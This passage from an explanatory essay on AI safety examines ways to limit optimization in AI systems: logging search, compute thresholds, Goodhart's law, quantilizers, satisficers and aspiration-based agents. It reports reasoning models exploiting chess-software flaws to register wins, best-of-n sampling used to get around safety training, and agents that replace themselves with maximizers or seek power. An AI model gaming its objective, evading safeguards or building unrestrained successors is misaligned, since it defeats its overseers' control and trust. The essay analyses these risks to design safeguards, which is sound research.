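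Other divergences give figures that differ far more. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the same divergence in the opposite direction, or about 1,430 bits for the same 1,000 draws. The reversed figure is so large because ordinary answers are often mediocre and the best of 1,000 almost never is. A 10.5-bit limit would permit the procedure under some of these definitions and forbid it under others.

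The number of draws can also overstate the optimization. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula behind the 8.5 bits, which many researchers had treated as exact, gives only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however many times the model draws, because after a few draws the better answer has almost certainly turned up. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is very improbable, which for 1,000 draws means a probability far below one in a million. That condition will often hold for long answers but never for yes-or-no answers.

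The number of draws, n, also depends on how engineers organize the search. They can have the model write its answer in blocks and keep the best version of each block before moving to the next. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and divergence with a tenth as many draws. Engineers could therefore meet a limit on n by using a more efficient search procedure, without making the system any weaker.

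### Breadth and permission

Suppose a system considers 1,000 ways to cut a factory's electricity bill. If it searches only within engineering, it may consider better insulation or running the furnaces at night. If it searches every subject area, it may also consider bribing an inspector or breaking into the power company's billing system. The amount of search is the same in both cases, but the second search is broader. Yudkowsky wants searches like the second to be rare and to require permission.

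The forum post *Tools want to become agents* gives one reason to worry about breadth. It imagines an AI that only finds plans for a controller with limited money, energy and social power. The best plan makes the most effective use of the controller's resources, which include the AI itself, and the AI is clever and might be able to improve itself. A search for the best plan of any kind could therefore find plans in which the AI does much more than give advice, while a search confined to insulation wouldn't.

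To enforce Yudkowsky's scheme, engineers would need to record the goal behind each search, the subject areas it drew on, the options it examined and the option it chose. The rejected options matter because a system that considers bribery before choosing insulation has still searched broadly.

The record would also have to connect each search to the one that prompted it. A system might search engineering and conclude that it needs cheaper steel, then search commerce and conclude that it needs a particular supplier's consent, then search psychology for ways to get it. If the log lists these searches separately, each looks routine, even though together they span three subjects. Somebody also has to decide where one subject ends and another begins. Coaxing a password out of a clerk could count as computer security or as psychology, so whether a system with permission to search only one of them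 finds it could depend on that decision.

Asking permission takes time. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that AIs that leave every action to human approval will be less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act on their own. This would be less of a problem for Yudkowsky's scheme, which requires approval only for the broad searches. But if a task needs many of these searches, operators will be under pressure to approve them without much thought.

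### Where a log would go

A conventional planning program examines options in specific lines of code, so a programmer can add code that records each option and its subject area. A neural network has no such lines. It passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers using values set in training. In a standard design, one pass takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the problem is trivial or hard. If the network compares options during a pass, the comparison is somewhere in millions of unlabeled intermediate numbers.

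Language models that reason in writing leave something like a log. But a model may also plan without writing the plan down, which *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) calls latent planning. To log this kind of search, engineers would first have to find it inside the network, and researchers have had some success at that in chess and in short pieces of text.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a tree search that explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search to learn whether it only recognizes patterns on the board or also looks ahead. With a single pass per position, the network alone still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

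The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version couldn't. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its internal activity for one square into a run on the original board. This technique, called activation patching, shows whether the network relies on the information stored at that square. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. A simple probe could also read that future move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

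This was good evidence of look-ahead, but a network can follow one line of play without comparing it with any other. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs of comparison in the same network. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. The network therefore seems to consider more than one line, but the experiments don't measure how many. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the traces of the latest moves were faint and varied greatly with the type of position.

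A count might not predict the network's behavior. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They gathered 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate. The look-ahead worked normally in them, but later layers shifted towards safer-looking moves. When they pushed the network's activity against that shift, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

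A network can find a dangerous plan and discard it. A log of its search would then alert a safety engineer to something the system wasn't going to do. But a small adjustment may be enough to make the system use the plan, and a log of its outputs would contain no sign of it.

### Planning in language models

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so a model that plans must represent words it hasn't reached yet. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that this representation cause the model to write the future word and also shape the words that lead up to it. They think that finding the representation isn't enough, because a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has predictable later output but isn't planning.

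In one of their tests, a model must give the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct word is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. The smallest always gave "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters usually gave "an" when "an" was correct. They also found features in the models that represented "accountant" before the model had written anything. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in mid-sized models that usually got the answer wrong.

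The evidence for longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets and found that they often identified a rhyme early but didn't shape the line to fit it. They contrast this with 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", that model used an internal feature for "rabbit" to write a second line that led up to that word.

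Ma and Rui tested rhyming in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could recover information about the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they referred back to the original rhyme word when producing the rhyme. A log based on probes would therefore have recorded a plan at a point where most of the models weren't using one.

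Models may also keep track of alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models preserve information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task. This preserved information is closer to the list of rejected options that a log would need, but a model can preserve information about an alternative without weighing it.

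The chess and rhyme experiments also relied on knowing what to look for, because a chess puzzle comes with its solution and a dictionary lists the rhymes. Engineers monitoring a system on a new problem wouldn't know in advance which sub-goals to train a probe to find. These methods can show that a particular plan is present, but they can't yet count the options a network considers or sort them by subject area, as a permission system would require.

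### Computing power as a stand-in

Arithmetic is much easier to count than search. Examining an option takes some computation, so the total number of operations sets an upper limit on the amount of search, even if nobody can tell how much of the arithmetic was search. Training compute is the number of operations used to set the network's internal numbers, and inference compute is the number used each time someone runs the trained network. Generating 1,000 answers and picking the best takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute as generating one, but no extra training compute.

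Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess risks, test the model for dangerous abilities, meet cybersecurity requirements and report serious incidents, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers under these rules, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

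Crossing the EU's threshold creates duties but doesn't make a model illegal. Some campaigners instead want a cap that would forbid training runs above a certain size. A cap comes closer to the minimality principle, but it would have the same weakness as the EU's threshold, because the capability achievable with a given amount of compute keeps rising.

The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with additional compute when the training method stays the same. At a sixfold annual decline,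 a capability that now takes 10²⁵ operations would take fewer than 10²³ in a little over two and a half years, below even the EU's lower threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year, mainly because the results differ across the three Llama families. A regulator who wanted a cap to keep the same meaning would not know whether to leave it unchanged each year, divide it by fifty, or choose something in between. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their single capability scale is a simplification, and a model might improve much faster at dangerous tasks than it does on average.

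Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it outperformed the older model on many useful tasks. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into one that reasons and follows instructions. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques could reduce the compute needed for pre-training, the earlier stage, by a factor of ten without loss of performance. A cap on training compute set just below the amount used for GPT-4.5 might therefore have blocked that model but allowed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI thought training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6.

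Smaller models can also fall below the EU's threshold. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train. That is less than a third of the threshold and at most a hundredth of the post's estimate for GPT-4.5.

It isn't clear which operations belong in the total. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went into experiments, which are a search for better designs. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a small one. If the large model's training isn't counted, the small model's total looks low because it omits much of the computation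 that went into it.

A limit on training compute also leaves people free to search as much as they like with the finished model, and users can even run the search themselves. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n sampling to get around models' safety training, essentially trying again until something works. Each attempt uses little computation, so only someone who adds up the attempts can see the whole search. A limit on inference compute would have to cover every copy of a model and everyone who uses it, which is very hard to enforce once people can run the model on their own machines.

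### Search that training has already done

Even a perfect count of search at the time of use would miss the search done during training. In training, Leela plays games against itself. It uses tree search to choose each move and records how often the search visited each possible move. Training then stores the results of these searches in the network by adjusting it to predict the visit counts. The finished network can suggest in one pass a move that the tree search once needed many visits to find.

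Developers do something similar with language models. Meta trained Llama 2 partly on answers it had selected by best-of-n sampling. In an idealized version of this, a developer trains a new model until its ordinary answers are exactly as good and as varied as the best of 1,000 from the old one. The number of draws falls from 1,000 to 1, but the answers are just as dangerous. The divergence from the old model is still 8.5 bits, though it also falls, to zero, if the developer adopts the new model as the baseline.

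A system may not need to have done the original search itself. Its training text might include a method for breaking into a certain kind of server that people took several years to develop. Repeating the method takes very little search or inference compute. Removing that knowledge from the system is a different kind of limit from limiting search. Conversely, a chess engine can examine millions of positions without endangering anyone.

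The same problem affects breadth. Suppose a system has learned a plan that combines computer security, finance and persuasion. If someone asks for the plan, the system can recall it without searching any of those areas, so Yudkowsky's permission check would never be triggered.

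## Mild optimization: limiting how hard a system pushes

A system that has already learned a dangerous plan can recall it without searching, but it still has to choose that plan over an ordinary one. That choice may depend on how hard the system pushes for a high score. In the example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops. An AI that optimizes as hard as it can might fill galaxies with pink cars, or devote huge resources to improving its score at the twentieth decimal place.

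Mildness is useful because every design probably has flaws, and hard optimization tends to find them. A small mistake in a scoring rule may do no harm if the system settles for an ordinary good plan, but a system that looks for the highest possible score will favor whichever plan exploits the mistake. Arbital recommends mildness as an extra layer of protection and warns designers against relying on it instead of fixing known flaws.

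### A modest goal and a threshold

A modest goal doesn't make an AI mild, because the AI can still increase its expected utility by making success more certain. If utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success beats one with a 0.999 probability. If each painted car has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not being pink, painting a second car raises the probability that at least one is pink from 0.999 to 0.999999.

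Penalizing the AI for the energy it uses would stop this. But the AI would then maximize the new score just as hard, and there would still be no penalty for anything the designers forgot to include.

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold, like the 0.95 in the broomstick example. It can paint one car pink and stop, or it can fill the galaxy with pink cars. The threshold allows mild plans but doesn't require them, and which plan the satisficer carries out depends on other factors, such as the order in which it considers its options.

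A satisficer may also replace itself with a maximizer. Building a maximizer to do the job is a very good way to get at least one car painted, so that plan passes the threshold too. Building another satisficer is acceptable, but so is building something else. A satisficer therefore lacks reflective stability, the property that an agent does not choose to replace its way of deciding with another. The change can also be gradual. At many points inside a program, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one, and the system becomes less mild each time it does so.

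Limiting only an AI's own effort wouldn't ensure mild optimization, because the AI could do very little itself and build a second system that optimizes without restraint. Arbital compares this to a clever but lazy person who builds an AGI because that is less work than doing the job. A measure of mildness therefore has to count the second system's optimization as well. A mild system could reasonably build another system that is just as mild.

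### What goes wrong when a system pushes hard

The score that a system optimizes is almost always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a poor guide once somebody optimizes for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, discusses four forms of the law. A company that hires programmers by a written test could run into all four.

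Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A test score reflects both skill and luck, so the top scorer among 1,000 candidates was probably lucky as well as skilled, and the company should expect that person to be less skilled than the score suggests. Extremal Goodhart appears outside the usual range. Faster candidates may tend to be better within that range, but someone who finishes in four seconds has probably ticked boxes at random.

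Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, good programmers tend to know a lot of jargon, but teaching candidates jargon raises their scores without improving their programs. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone exploits the proxy on purpose, such as a candidate who buys the answers.

Mildness helps most with the extremal form, because a system that doesn't push far is more likely to stay where the proxy works. It helps less with the causal form, because teaching a moderate amount of jargon is as useless as teaching a lot. The adversarial form is the hardest to test for. *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and that an adversary produced by the system's own optimization won't appear until the optimization is strong enough. Good behavior at a mild setting may therefore be little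 evidence of good behavior at a stronger one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model, a network that scores answers, stand in for what people want. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used these as proxies. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, leveled off and eventually fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score roughly followed

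R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone.

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the true score declined. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual remedy in reinforcement learning, penalizing the language model for diverging from its original behavior. In their experiments, the penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no better true score, so it did little more than stopping earlier would have.

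Their models were small by current standards, but newer systems also exploit proxies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess engine. When the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

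Gao and colleagues could find the peak because their "true" score came from a network they could query as often as they liked. Nobody has such a network for a real task. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. Their argument concerns how often the error (the difference between the proxy and the goal) takes extreme values. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, while one in a thousand gets an equally high score by mistake. Among the plans with top scores, the mistakes outnumber the excellent plans by about a thousand to one.

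Mathematical results on Goodhart's law distinguish three cases. In benign Goodhart, extreme quality is more common than extreme error, so optimizing the proxy harder continues to help. In weak Goodhart, extreme errors are more common, and the proxy's correlation with the goal shrinks to zero among top-scoring options, so further optimization is useless. In strong Goodhart, that correlation becomes negative and further optimization makes things worse, in some cases without limit. To know which case applies, a developer would need a formula for the true goal, and developers use proxies because they lack one.

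Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI, so they call for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the network can represent. The mathematical results hold only for particular families of probability distributions, so the claim about the default is a judgment. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, nobody knows whether a given stopping point leaves a margin, so their argument supports caution more strongly than any particular limit.

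### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits the damage without anyone having to find the breaking point. MIRI announced her work in *New paper*. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution, ranked by expected score. The baseline might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. With q = 0.1, it picks a random action from the best tenth of what the person might do. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything the person might conceivably do.

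Suppose an AI is scored on how few people die of cancer. It could score well by giving people another fatal illness first. People who work on cancer would almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on their behavior would be unlikely to do it either, even though the scoring rule rewards it.

The guarantee follows from a little arithmetic. Let D(a) be the probability of an action a under the baseline. The quantilizer keeps only the top actions, which together have probability q, and divides their probabilities by q so that they again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

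Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative, and let h be the expected harm of the baseline, the sum of D(a)c(a) over all actions. The expected harm of the quantilizer is then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = h/q.

An example from *Embedded Agency* shows what this means. If one apple in a heap of 1,000 is rotten, a random pick is rotten with probability 0.1%. If somebody instead picks at random from the 100 shiniest apples, the probability is at most 1%, ten times higher, however shininess and rot are related. It reaches 1% if the rotten apple is among those 100, and stays at 0.1% if shininess and rot are unrelated.

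The designers need only a baseline whose total expected harm is low, and don't have to know which actions are harmful. This is an advantage for the minimality principle, because q can be defined without a list of dangerous thoughts. A strategy that makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline can't guarantee the same bound, because all of the baseline's harm might lie in that one action. Arbital describes a quantilizer as an agent that prepares for an adversary who can make any improbable outcome terrible.

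A quantilizer also differs from a system with a penalty on average divergence because its cap applies to every single action. A system could copy the baseline 99.9% of the time and otherwise take an action that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the baseline. Its divergence from the baseline would be only about 0.02 bits, so almost any penalty would be very small, even though the rare action would have become a million times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could make that action at most a thousand times more likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since n draws can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

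In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a divergence penalty can fail if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough. A system can then reach an enormous proxy score with very little divergence from the baseline, while doing no better than the baseline by the true score. The reward models they tested didn't seem to have errors of this kind, but they warned that future ones might.

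The proof of the quantilizer's guarantee assumes that harm is never negative. Suppose instead that half of the baseline's actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half have hidden costs of 1,000. The baseline looks harmless on average, but if the costly actions have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee and only pure imitation has one. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers. Quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the proxy may greatly overrate an action but can't greatly underrate one.

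### The price of the guarantee

The same cap that limits harm also limits success. If the baseline succeeds at the task with probability p, the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. To succeed with probability s, it therefore needs

s ≤ p/q, and so q ≤ p/s.

Putting the largest permissible q into the harm bound gives

h/q = s × h/p.

This guarantee can't be improved. It depends on the ratio of h, the baseline's probability of causing harm, to p, its probability of succeeding.

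Suppose the only harm that matters is a catastrophe, the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and the designers want a 90% chance of success. The table gives the result for three tasks and also shows the strength of selection in bits, log₂(1/q).

| Baseline's chance of success (p) | Largest q that allows 90% success | Bits | Best possible bound on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
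| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 9.8 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 16.5 | 9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 900 billion | 39.7 | 900,000 |

The bound of 0.09% might be acceptable if the task is important enough. A bound of 900,000 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With that bound, the calculation no longer rules out a catastrophe, though the quantilizer won't necessarily cause one.

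With these figures, if the designers tolerate at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, the guarantee holds only while q is at least one in 10,000, which puts the danger threshold at 13.3 bits. The sufficiency threshold for the one-in-a-thousand task is 9.8 bits, so the quantilizer can be likely to succeed while the guarantee still holds. For the one-in-a-trillion task, the sufficiency threshold is 39.7 bits, so the guarantee stops holding long before the quantilizer is likely to succeed.

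A pivotal act probably resembles the one-in-a-trillion task more than the one-in-a-thousand task, because nobody would need an AI for it if ordinary human behavior had a good chance of stopping every dangerous AI project. The designers could choose a baseline that is more likely to succeed, such as the behavior of the best engineers given the right tools. But people with the tools for a drastic act may also be more likely to cause a catastrophe, and if h rises as fast as p, the ratio doesn't improve.

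Nobody knows h or p for such a task either. Engineers would need to observe about three million baseline actions without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that h is no higher than one in a million. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted baselines would come from, and adds that q works like a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company whose quantilizer isn't quite good enough will be tempted to turn the knob a little further.

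Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because bits add up over separate decisions. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. If the harm comes from a sequence of actions that each look innocent, the bound for a single decision does not help. Designers could instead have the system choose a complete plan once, but then they would need a baseline over complete plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

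### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games by giving them a proxy that differed from the true score. In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true score subtracted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

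The baselines came from recordings of people playing: 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy score and trained a network to imitate the best ones. For comparison, he trained a network to imitate all the recorded games and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

In all three games, the maximizer got a high proxy score and a low true score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true score than the maximizer in every game. This is expected under Goodhart's law, since Carey had chosen proxies that fail when optimized hard.

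The comparison with imitation was less encouraging. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but the milder quantilizers hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory didn't predict this pattern, because the clearest success came in Hopper and the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where trapping the ball could only lower the true score. One possible reason is that the networks only approximated the quantilizers in the proofs. The experiments give reasonable evidence that a mild optimizer can beat a maximizer on a bad proxy, but weaker evidence that it beats copying people.

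### Building a successor

The objection that a satisficer may build a maximizer has less force against a quantilizer. MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never hand a job to an unrestrained maximizer, the baseline gives that action a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can multiply it by at most 1/q. According to Arbital, this is the most important idea in the proposal, because a quantilizer isn't indifferent between becoming a maximizer and staying as it is.

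*Embedded Agency* is more pessimistic, saying that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of deciding when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Both positions seem defensible, since they concern different things. Suppose the baseline assigns a probability of one in a billion to building a maximizer. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in a million. But nothing in the design makes it prefer a successor with the same q and baseline. If it builds some other kind of agent, the original guarantee covers the decision to build it, but covers the consequences only if the designers counted them as part of the baseline's harm.

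The baseline may also be less safe than the example suggests. Programmers often write code that picks the highest-scoring option, which is harmless for most purposes, and a quantilizer that imitates them would do the same. Building a maximizer might therefore be an ordinary action, which the cap does little to prevent.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found a further problem with agents that settle for slightly less than the best. They study an agent whose expected future utility is always at most ε below the maximum when it starts. This is a fair description of a satisficer with a threshold just below the maximum. The agent discounts the future, so that utility one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. If it changes itself in a way that will lose utility δ at step t, the loss counts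 as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent tolerates this as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, so the later loss can be as large as

δ = ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the most the agent could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67 it can reach 10, which is everything.

This is a worst case that assumes the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody can correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They also found that an agent that optimizes perfectly, but with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function, doesn't deteriorate over time. This result assumes that the wrong utility function is never off by more than a small amount in any situation. That excludes the extreme errors that make Goodhart's law dangerous, so the result supports maximizers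 less than it seems to. A perfect maximizer whose goal is a seriously flawed proxy may keep that goal permanently.

### How much depends on the baseline

A mild agent may still tend to gain power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six different orders. A maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 is certain to survive under two orders and has an even chance under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

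Most goals favor survival because it leads to more possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result for many kinds of decision-making, including satisficers, quantilizers and agents that take the best of several random options. Roughly, if one set of options contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many versions of the agent's goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller. Positions of power tend to keep many options open, so agents tend to choose them under most goals.

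The satisficer's average chance of survival over the six orders is two-thirds, the same as for an agent that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random. So the theorem shows only that the outcome depends largely on how many endings of each kind are available when an agent's preference over them is weak, not that the satisficer tries hard to survive. A weak preference could still be dangerous if most of the available outcomes require power over people.

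For quantilizers, the theorem assumes a uniform baseline, in which every option is equally likely. Few designers would choose one, for the same reason that a random arrangement of atoms makes a poor baseline for a living planet. If the baseline comes from human behavior and people rarely seize power, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to seize power as the baseline, however many options power would open up.

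A related argument is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer limited to short plans. Suppose that strategies are computer programs and the baseline chooses each bit by coin toss. Any particular 20-bit program then has a probability of about one in a million, so a quantilizer with q of one in a million should score about as well as the best 20-bit program. Conversely, a fixed list of a few million random strategies would almost certainly include one from the top millionth, and stating its position would take about 22 bits. The quantilizer therefore does as well as a maximizer with a 20-bit limit on its plans, apart from a difference of a few bits. A short plan can be an instruction to start a powerful program, so anyone who doubts that restricting an AI's output makes it safe has reason to doubt the quantilizer too.

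The argument works for random programs, but it fails for a baseline of human behavior. A short program that designs a virus may be fairly likely to come from coin tosses but extremely unlikely to come from an accountant. A quantilizer that used the accountant's behavior as its baseline would be far less likely to run that program than a maximizer that could consider any short program. Both objections show that q doesn't measure danger by itself. A q of one in a million could be quite safe with one baseline and dangerous with another, so a regulator who limited only q would do little to reduce the danger.

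### Aiming for a range

A different approach gives the agent a target range instead of a score to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) calls such a target an aspiration. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent tries to bring the expected numbers of apples and oranges and the expected cost within the permitted set, and has no reason to push them further once they are there.

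Before it acts, the agent works out which expected totals are achievable. It then chooses an action, sets a suitable target for the situation that follows, and repeats this until the task is over. It can choose randomly between actions to hit the target on average. If it aims for an average of five pink cars, and one action leads to three cars while another leads to nine, it can take the first with probability two-thirds and the second with probability one-third.

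Many different policies will usually meet the same target, so Dima and colleagues favor the safer ones. One of their criteria steers the agent away from situations where it could make the world very unpredictable, whether by failing or by choice. Another keeps it close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. They advise against maximizing these criteria, because Goodhart's law would then apply to the safety measures instead of the task. Instead, the agent chooses actions at random, giving higher probabilities to those that look safer.

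They also compare their agent with a satisficer. If the user asks for an expected total of at least some amount, the agent starts out like a satisficer, because the target includes the maximum. But its later targets can be narrower and may exclude the maximum, in which case the agent avoids maximizing where a satisficer might still do it.

The method guarantees that the agent fulfills a feasible aspiration, but it needs a complete model of a finite environment, including the probability of every result of every action. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary attempts to learn the necessary quantities by reinforcement learning. An agent can also meet a target for the expected total by gambling, since painting either no cars or ten, with equal probability, averages five. A range doesn't exclude drastic methods either, since an agent could take over a paint factory and still paint exactly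 five cars. The extra criteria have to prevent this, but they are heuristics without a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

### The cost in performance

A developer might accept all of this and still decide that mildness sacrifices too much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, acknowledges that safer designs can perform worse. It recommends measuring the loss on realistic tasks and then trying to reduce it. For one such design, which gives an AI only well-defined tasks and clearly limited resources, DeepMind considers the loss arguably small.

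Whether mildness reduces performance depends on how performance is measured. In Carey's games, the maximizer scored best on the proxy, but the quantilizers did better on the true score. Holding a system back worsens the results when the developer's proxy is accurate and improves them when the proxy is badly flawed. Because the developer sees only the proxy's score, mildness will tend to look harmful even where it helps. It will look most harmful under strong Goodhart, where pushing harder keeps raising the proxy score while making the results worse.

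A builder who follows the minimality principle has one task and gains nothing from performance beyond what that task requires, so a single value of q might be enough. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has customers who bring tasks of every difficulty. A value of q strict enough for painting a car would make the assistant useless for hard research, while one loose enough for hard research would provide almost no protection when somebody asks for a pink car. The company would therefore have to set q separately for each task, estimating each time how likely the baseline is to succeed and to do harm.

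## Domain knowledge: limiting what a system knows about

A company that can't find one setting of q to suit every job could build a separate system for each and teach it only what that job requires. A car-painting system that had never learned virology couldn't plan to use a virus without first learning about viruses.

Limiting knowledge suits the minimality principle because the dangers Yudkowsky lists correspond fairly closely to particular subjects. Building nanotechnology takes physics and chemistry, breaking into computers takes computer security, and manipulating people takes psychology. A designer who knew that a task required only physics and chemistry could try to leave out computer security and psychology, as in the behaviorist genie.

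But domain knowledge is a list of levels, one for each subject, so we would still have to weigh different kinds of danger against each other. Even the level for one subject is hard to measure, because someone has to decide where the subject begins and ends.

### What counts as a domain

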